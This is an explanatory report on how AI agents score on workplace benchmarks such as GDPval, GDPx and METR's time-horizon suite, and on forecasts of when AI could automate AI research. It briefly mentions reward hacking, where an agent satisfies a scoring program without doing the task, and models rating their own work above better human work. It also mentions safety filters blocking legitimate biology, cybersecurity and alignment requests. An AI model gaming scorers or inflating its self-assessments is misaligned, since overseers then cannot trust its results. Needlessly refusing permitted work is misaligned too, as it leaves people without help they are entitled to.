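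A report like this could meet 13 of 20 equally weighted requirements, with code that runs, labelled charts and clear writing, and still have a main conclusion that is wrong. Someone would have to notice the error, trace it back to the text limit, rerun the experiment and rewrite the findings. Meeting the remaining 35% of the requirements could therefore easily take more than 35% of the work. Hong and colleagues suspect that models earn many of their points on the easier requirements, and they say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these deliverables if an employee had submitted it.

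That last standard is demanding, because people's first drafts often need revision too. A new employee would get comments and a second chance, and might then reach 100%. The test didn't measure how well the models would do with the same help.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models matched a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre. The models also tended to rate their own output above better human work, which is another reason to be wary of AI judges.

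The finding that no model met the standard may partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch drops tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The set is also small and comes from a single organisation whose own staff set the standard.

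### Why the scores are so far apart

*AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July that agents completed only about one in four tasks on a new benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, apparently Agents' Last Exam. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of 206 tasks made with 14 specialist companies. The top score was 12%, from Claude Opus 5.5 (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026).

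| Test | Kind of work | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single office tasks with clear instructions | Tasks on which experts rate the AI's work as good or better | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Research, design and data work at one organisation | Share of requirements met | 82% (Fable 5.2) |
| Berkeley benchmark | Work tasks | Tasks completed | About 25% |
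| GDPx | Very hard specialist tasks | Task results, all-or-nothing in law and finance | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Projects that match the professional's standard | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

GPT-5.5 has the highest GDPval score but completed only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so the gaps between the best scores don't come from comparing different models. GDPval tests many of the things that language models do best, such as writing and analysis, while the Index includes a lot of visual and audio work that an agent can only do by operating unfamiliar software. The Index also has a stricter standard. For example, a ring design that a jeweller can't use fails even if the picture looks good.

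Partial credit makes an even bigger difference, because without it occasional faults add up, as in the eight-piece launch campaign. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an agent meets each one 65% of the time. With partial credit it scores 65% on average, but if faults are again independent, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. If it improves to 82% on each requirement, it meets all ten about 14% of the time. By this rough calculation, Epoch's 82% and the Index's 15.8% could describe agents of similar ability, and a moderate improvement can multiply the number of projects that pass.

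GDPx scores reflect both strict marking and a deliberate choice of hard tasks. The benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, quantitative trading, law and finance. At launch, almost every model scored zero in law and finance, where SemiAnalysis gives no partial credit. Yet OpenAI had reported a score of 88.5% for the older GPT-5.5 on its own investment-banking tasks. Both results can be right, because Kan and colleagues were looking for tasks that the best models would rarely solve. They say they needed real specialists to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that are hard for the right reasons and that models solve less than 20% of the time. Low scores were therefore expected, and they don't show how much of a banker's ordinary week an agent could handle.

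Some models' GDPx scores are also lowered by safety filters that block requests on dangerous subjects, which affects tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) therefore published a second ranking without those three fields in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think either ranking is defensible. A blocked request is a failure for a biologist who needs the answer, but it reveals little about what the model could do without the filter.

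GDPx's difficulty does make it good at detecting improvement. By 26 November, less than four weeks after launch, GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the top score from 12% to 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

Researchers also disagree about which work a test should include. Kan and colleagues think it was a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET's classification of occupations, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam did. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where better answers are worth a high price, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. That is a reasonable way to track the most capable models, but those three fields include a great deal of paid work, and a test without them can't show how much of the economy's work agents could take on. A broad sample of ordinary tasks is more informative for that purpose, even if many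 of them are easy for the best models.

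## How fast are agents improving?

On software tasks that a program can score, the task length that the best AI agents can handle has recently been doubling every three to four and a half months. On a much broader set of written tasks, the share of AI answers that experienced workers would accept without edits has been rising by eight to ten percentage points a year. These rates differ partly because they are calculated differently and partly because programming differs from other work.

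### From human timings to a time horizon

The best-known measure of agents' progress is METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent is likely to complete half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

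The agent then attempts every task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without really doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, H is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, so they are zero when t equals H and the chance of success is 50%.

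METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average of roughly 0.6 for β, which measures how steeply an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. With that value, an agent with a four-hour horizon (50% success on four-hour tasks) would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks, 35% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

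These percentages are averages over tasks that vary a lot. METR found that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of two-hour task every day may therefore find that it nearly always works or nearly always fails.

In three years, the horizons of leading models have grown from minutes to hours. The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), except the Opus 4.6 estimate, which is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

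| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

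### Why longer tasks are harder

The more steps a task has, the more likely an agent is to fail at one of them. If a task has 20 steps and the agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this model to explain why horizons could grow exponentially. If ε is the chance of failure at each step, the number of steps an agent can get through with probability q is

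n = ln q ÷ ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) ÷ ε

At 95% reliability per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 13.5 steps. At 97.5%, it has the same chance of completing about 27 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can finish half the time. A user might barely notice the difference on a single step, but it raises the chance of finishing a 20-step task from 36% to 60%.

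Error rates typically fall as a power law in the computing power used for training, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by the same proportion. The model therefore predicts a steady doubling time as long as developers keep multiplying their computing power at a steady rate.

METR's data don't fit this simple model very well. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, an agent that completed half of its four-hour tasks would complete 25% of eight-hour tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. The curve with a β of 0.6 gives 35% and 23%. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and some long ones happen to suit the agent.

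Repeated attempts also suggest that failure depends heavily on features of the task other than its length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the outcome of each attempt depended only on the agent and the task's length, all of an agent's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that METR's curve does not describe how an agent's risk of failure builds up during a long task, because the curve compares different tasks, each scored at the end. It would describe this only if the opening steps of a long task were as easy to get through as a short task with the same number of steps, and that assumption failed in a controlled test.

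### The shrinking doubling time

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from models' results instead of human timings, also found a doubling time of about seven months at an 80% success threshold.

Progress has sped up on both the old and new versions of METR's task suite. With the new, larger suite of 228 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. The old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. Progress looks faster on the new suite because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon, for example, rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes.

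Even a forecast that allowed for faster growth now looks too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave it a one-in-five chance of passing 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5, which was two and a half months older. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

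The 12-hour estimate is very rough, as its wide interval suggests. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where the model would start to fail. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was noisy, according to Understanding AI. The suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

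Critics have also questioned the human completion times. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in these times would matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people's times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

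An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the growth rate, because it moves every horizon by the same factor. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, for example if METR timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the growth and about reliability. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit different growth paths, which would diverge in the future. It also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The size of that correction is debatable, since METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks alike. According to the same analysis, even a tenfold error would change a milestone's expected date by only about a year.

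### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR addressed some of these problems in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

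Two of the new tests show the weakness. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose tests like these to learn how close AI is to automating AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running as well as running them.

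The weakness is probably related to how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the improvement in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

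A single round of tests can't show how quickly judgement is improving, but successive models still differ noticeably on verifiable tasks. In its summary of a pre-release test, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on such tasks, based mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task and information from Anthropic. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

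### If the trend continued

Suppose the best agents have a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, about halfway between the 89 and 131 days that METR measured in January. After two doublings, or about seven months, the horizon would be 160 hours, roughly a working month. Reaching 2,000 hours, a working year, would take 5.6 doublings from the start, or about 20 months.

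The projected date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 40 hours, agents would reach a horizon of one working year about four months later. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it did originally, reaching one working year would take more than three years instead of 20 months.

This calculation assumes that whatever has driven recent progress, including growth in computing power, will continue. It also assumes that each doubling of task length adds about the same amount of difficulty, even far beyond the lengths METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian found that this isn't always true within the tested range. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, and related difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line.

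Difficulty barely increased between task lengths of two and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that follows this pattern also predicted success on tasks not used in the fitting better than a straight line did, on all 12 measures tested.

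Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They scored each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting the score into human hours. Once rescaled, the scores followed METR's chart almost exactly, so the steady past growth is unlikely to be just a by-product of the conversion. But they see no reason why the same trend should hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the current suite. The next few doublings in task length could be unusually easy, like those between two and 30 minutes, or unusually hard.

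It is also unclear what a year-long task would look like. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. A real example would be debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent with a one-year horizon would still fail at half of year-long tasks.

### A broader test with worker ratings

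Software tasks with automatic scoring make up only a small part of paid work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers a much wider range. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out the O*NET task descriptions on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. From these they created about 12,000 specific assignments covering 6,648 tasks. They collected 41 models' answers and more than 60,000 ratings from people with relevant work experience.

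The raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. A 7 meant the answer only just met the requirements but the manager could use it without edits. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways in which AI might improve. In a "crashing wave", success rates drop steeply as tasks get longer, so models go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a "rising tide", success rates vary little with task length, so models get gradually better at short and long tasks alike.

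The curve they found is very flat:

log-odds of an acceptable answer = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time)

With time in minutes, the unit that fits the 60% average, the log-odds of success for a one-hour task are 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.78 = 0.54, or a 63% chance. For a ten-hour task they are 1.02 − 0.27 × 2.78 = 0.27, or 57%. Making the task ten times as long lowers the chance of success by only about six percentage points. In half of the 22 job families in the study, including legal work, task length had no statistically detectable effect on success.

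Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on tasks of every length. The best available models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, Mertens and colleagues estimate that by 2030 models would produce acceptable answers to most such tasks 88% to 97% of the time, and work better than an average employee's 78% to 91% of the time.

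They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes that growth in computing power and improvements in training methods won't slow. The projection also assumes that the logistic curve holds at high success rates, where they have little data. An alternative formula gave similar results, but the last few percentage points could still take much longer than projected.

The 60% average calls for even more caution because each assignment included all the necessary information and asked for no more than 700 words. The models didn't have to open files, operate software or ask a client questions. Around the time the study ended, the best agent tested on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the index's freelance projects.

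The design may also help explain the flat curve. A task in the survey might take a worker ten hours, eight of them spent finding information. If the prompt already contains that information, the model's task is much shorter than the worker's. Mertens and colleagues considered whether inaccurate estimates of task length could also have flattened the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's results.

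### Why the rates look so different

In the MIT study, the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR found. But success rates in the study fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success is enough to double the length. Near 60% success, each doubling corresponds to a gain of only about two percentage points, so four or five doublings a year add up to roughly nine points. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

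On METR's steeper curves, doubling an agent's time horizon raises its success rate much more. With a β of 0.6, a doubling raises success on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 65%. An agent would succeed on about 14% of tasks eight times as long as its horizon, and on about 86% of the same tasks after six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes less than two years, so a programmer whose work consisted of such tasks would experience the improvement as sudden, like a crashing wave.

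The choice of measure explains only part of the difference. The odds of success grow about 1.4-fold each year at the MIT study's rate, and about fivefold at METR's 131-day doubling time and average slope. So agents have been improving faster at METR's software tasks, which fits the idea that training works best where a program can check the answer. Human ratings may also understate progress, because raters can disagree about a usable answer.

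A time horizon is informative only if longer tasks are clearly harder for AI. When METR compared different fields, it excluded any benchmark where doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half the models. In the MIT study, doubling the length raised the odds of failure by about 8%. The MIT curve fitted to all 41 models gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. The 80% horizon is far outside the range of the data, but it shows how little a manager can learn about this kind of work from a single horizon.

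The length of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects also didn't reliably predict whether agents could complete them. An agent that can't shape a prong in 3D software may fail at a short jewellery project but easily complete a longer job that only needs code. Length predicts success better among similar tasks, as in METR's suite, where a longer task usually has more parts to get right. GDPval falls somewhere in between, since win rates fell as tasks got longer.

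Sceptics argue that METR's time horizons are especially misleading for research inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes.

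This is good evidence against using METR's hours to predict what an agent can do in ordinary research. But the 80% threshold makes the gap look larger if success depends only weakly on length. In the MIT study, frontier models reached 60% success on 1.5-hour tasks in 2024, but they never reached 80% on tasks longer than about five minutes. If just over a fifth of a company's tasks at every length were impossible for an agent because of missing permissions or unclear requests, the agent could never reach 80%, even if it did everything else perfectly.

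Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A block of impossible tasks could explain this, because the horizon would stall as agents approached the highest success rate possible. A flat curve would have the opposite effect, making the horizon grow faster for a given gain in success. Success rates on tasks that people can complete with the same files and permissions would help show whether the agents or the tasks were limiting the horizon.

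## When might agents match people across most paid work?

Forecasts of when AI will match people run from 2027 to well into the next century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Some ask when AI could replace the researchers at an AI company, some when it could do all the work people do on computers, and some when machines could do every job, including physical ones. In November 2026, forecasts for AI research moved to much earlier dates, mainly because of evidence from a single company, Anthropic.

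### Different targets, different dates

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

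In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Automating white-collar work doesn't require robots.

AI researchers give much later dates when asked about every occupation. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. The 69-year gap is inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks and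 the second date should therefore be no later than the first.

The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. These answers are three years old and predate nearly all the results described so far, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers would predict today. But the 69-year gap is a good reason to check the exact question before comparing any two forecasts.

### How AI could speed up AI research

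The forecasts for 2027 depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more. In a reply to a sceptic on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, a reader argued that AI companies may be able to automate research engineering within a few years. From that point, human researchers without AI help might need about five more years to build AI that can do all of AI research. But they would have AI help, and if it made progress five times as fast, the work would take about one year.

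Each improvement in AI may be harder to find than the last, so using AI to speed up AI research will accelerate progress only if research speed grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build and doubles the speed of research. If each later generation needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before and doubles research speed again, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than seven. If each generation raised research speed by only 20%, the waits would grow from 12 months to 15, then almost 19.

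Faster coding also speeds up research by less than people might expect. If a share f of a researcher's time goes on coding, and AI makes coding k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

If a researcher spends half their time coding and coding becomes eight times faster, they work about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double their speed. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, made a similar calculation. Another said that in practice a team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

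Experiments also need computing power, and AI can't produce more chips by writing better code. A company with ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips would have to choose its experiments more carefully or run each one with less computing power. AI could help with both, which is why some forecasters expect a "software-only" loop, driven by better algorithms without extra hardware. One of the main disagreements is how far that loop could go.

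### Evidence from inside the companies

The most detailed evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

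The main published measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

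The estimated acceleration depends a lot on the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of handling the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the earlier numbers were too low, 1.9 is presumably an overestimate.

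Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the strongest part of the case. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the acceleration is real but concedes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. That jump might have a cause other than the feedback loop, such as a larger model. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump because they continue the faster trend. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that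 analysis too.

Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment.

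A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are compatible, because AI could contribute a lot and still only keep the trend steady if improvements were getting harder to find. Anthropic may also use AI differently or have measured its progress differently. The most dramatic evidence comes from one company, and at least one major competitor had not seen the same thing by October.

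### The case for 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, which is about the same. Their estimate is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was under 4%.

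They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds people up, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
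| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only loop takes off | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's own full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The extrapolation of research taste assumes that the recent, faster pace continues, and it needs no feedback loop. The full model gives an earlier date because it also allows AI to speed up progress further and usually starts with AI that has better research taste. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, it predicted a later date, because its growth was then slower than in most runs that matched the November figure alone.

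The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them start from Anthropic's data or from METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, the dates they give will all tend to be too early. If the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers is closer to the truth, and AI is again responsible for 80% of it, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3 times. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so 1.3 would not be very surprising.

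On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues point out that AI would have to make employees far more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold. If progress grows with the square root of research labour when computing power is fixed, AI would have to make employees 1.7², or almost three times, as productive.

The group's earlier forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder, which should come before the Superhuman AI Researcher, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

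In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed its dates but switched its preferred method from one based on METR's time horizons to extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. The earlier method was limited because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The November report superseded the August forecast within three months. Revisions of a year or more in such a short time suggest that the next few months of data could change the date substantially again.

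Others have also revised their forecasts since the METR report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon. But both follow AI closely, and Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain. As recently as August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, described a much slower path, on which AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade.

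### The case for later

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They disagree with the 2027 forecasts mainly because most tests of automated AI research use tasks that are easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. METR's twofold figure is also about well-specified tasks. If models are improving quickly on such tasks but slowly on the rest, an index of well-specified tasks would show rapid acceleration long before AI could replace a researcher.

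Their best evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which describes a test of whole research projects. Agents received the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer it. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

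This method avoids the randomness of ordinary peer review, and the agents couldn't look up the answers because the original papers were unpublished. But two projects are a very small sample. The graders had also spent months on the same questions and may have judged other approaches harshly, although harsh grading would less easily explain a complete failure to make progress. METR's newest tests had a similar result, with its researchers finding none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

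People who expect automation soon can reply that AI can speed up projects without running them alone. A researcher who chooses the question and hands the engineering to an agent could finish much sooner, even if the agent would fail the test. This could explain how Anthropic's progress doubled in speed while agents still failed at open-ended research. It also makes the doubling weaker evidence for full automation than it seems. Once agents do all the engineering, any further gain has to come from choosing better questions, which is what agents are worst at.

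Another reply is that agents will eventually manage open-ended tasks too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier test in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which meant dealing with a real outside organisation. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. But people already know how to publish an app, even if the process is messy, whereas research requires the agent to answer a question when no established procedure exists.

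The pseudonymous blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that if AI can't do a task, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next training run. This probably works well for common office procedures. It is less promising for skills that leave few traces on a screen, such as noticing that a client is unhappy, and for decisions whose results take years to appear. A recording shows what a scientist chose to study but not whether a different choice would have been better. Companies also have less reason to pay for recordings of rare, poorly paid work.

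Limits on computing power could delay all of the targets. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would slow progress unless AI made up the difference. METR found that extra computing power doesn't explain the recent acceleration. This helps the case for 2027 because it suggests that software can keep improving quickly for a while even if computing power grows more slowly.

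Once AI can do a job, it will still take time to be adopted across the economy. Kapoor and colleagues expect how long this takes to depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. They mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, which uses "normal" to include inventions as important as electricity and the internet.

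Many forecasters who expect superintelligence soon think it would overcome such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues respond that these forecasters don't explain how it would do so in practice. A superintelligent lawyer would still need a court to accept its filings. But the obstacles are much weaker inside an AI company, which can hand its own coding and experiments to AI without asking a regulator or persuading customers. AI research could therefore be among the first work AI takes over almost completely, years before law or medicine, even if agents were equally good at all three.

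### A forecast for one person's job

Most forecasts are about broad milestones, but in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), an Epoch AI researcher made forecasts for three tasks from their own work. The researcher spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each task, then estimated when an agent would do it well enough for real use.

The hardest task for a person was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. This would take someone familiar with the model several days. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were badly wrong. The researcher gave a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.

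The 50% date for writing a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments, was late 2028 or early 2029. Claude Opus 4.5 received around 40 comments on its draft and fixed some problems while creating others. The researcher would rather have started over.

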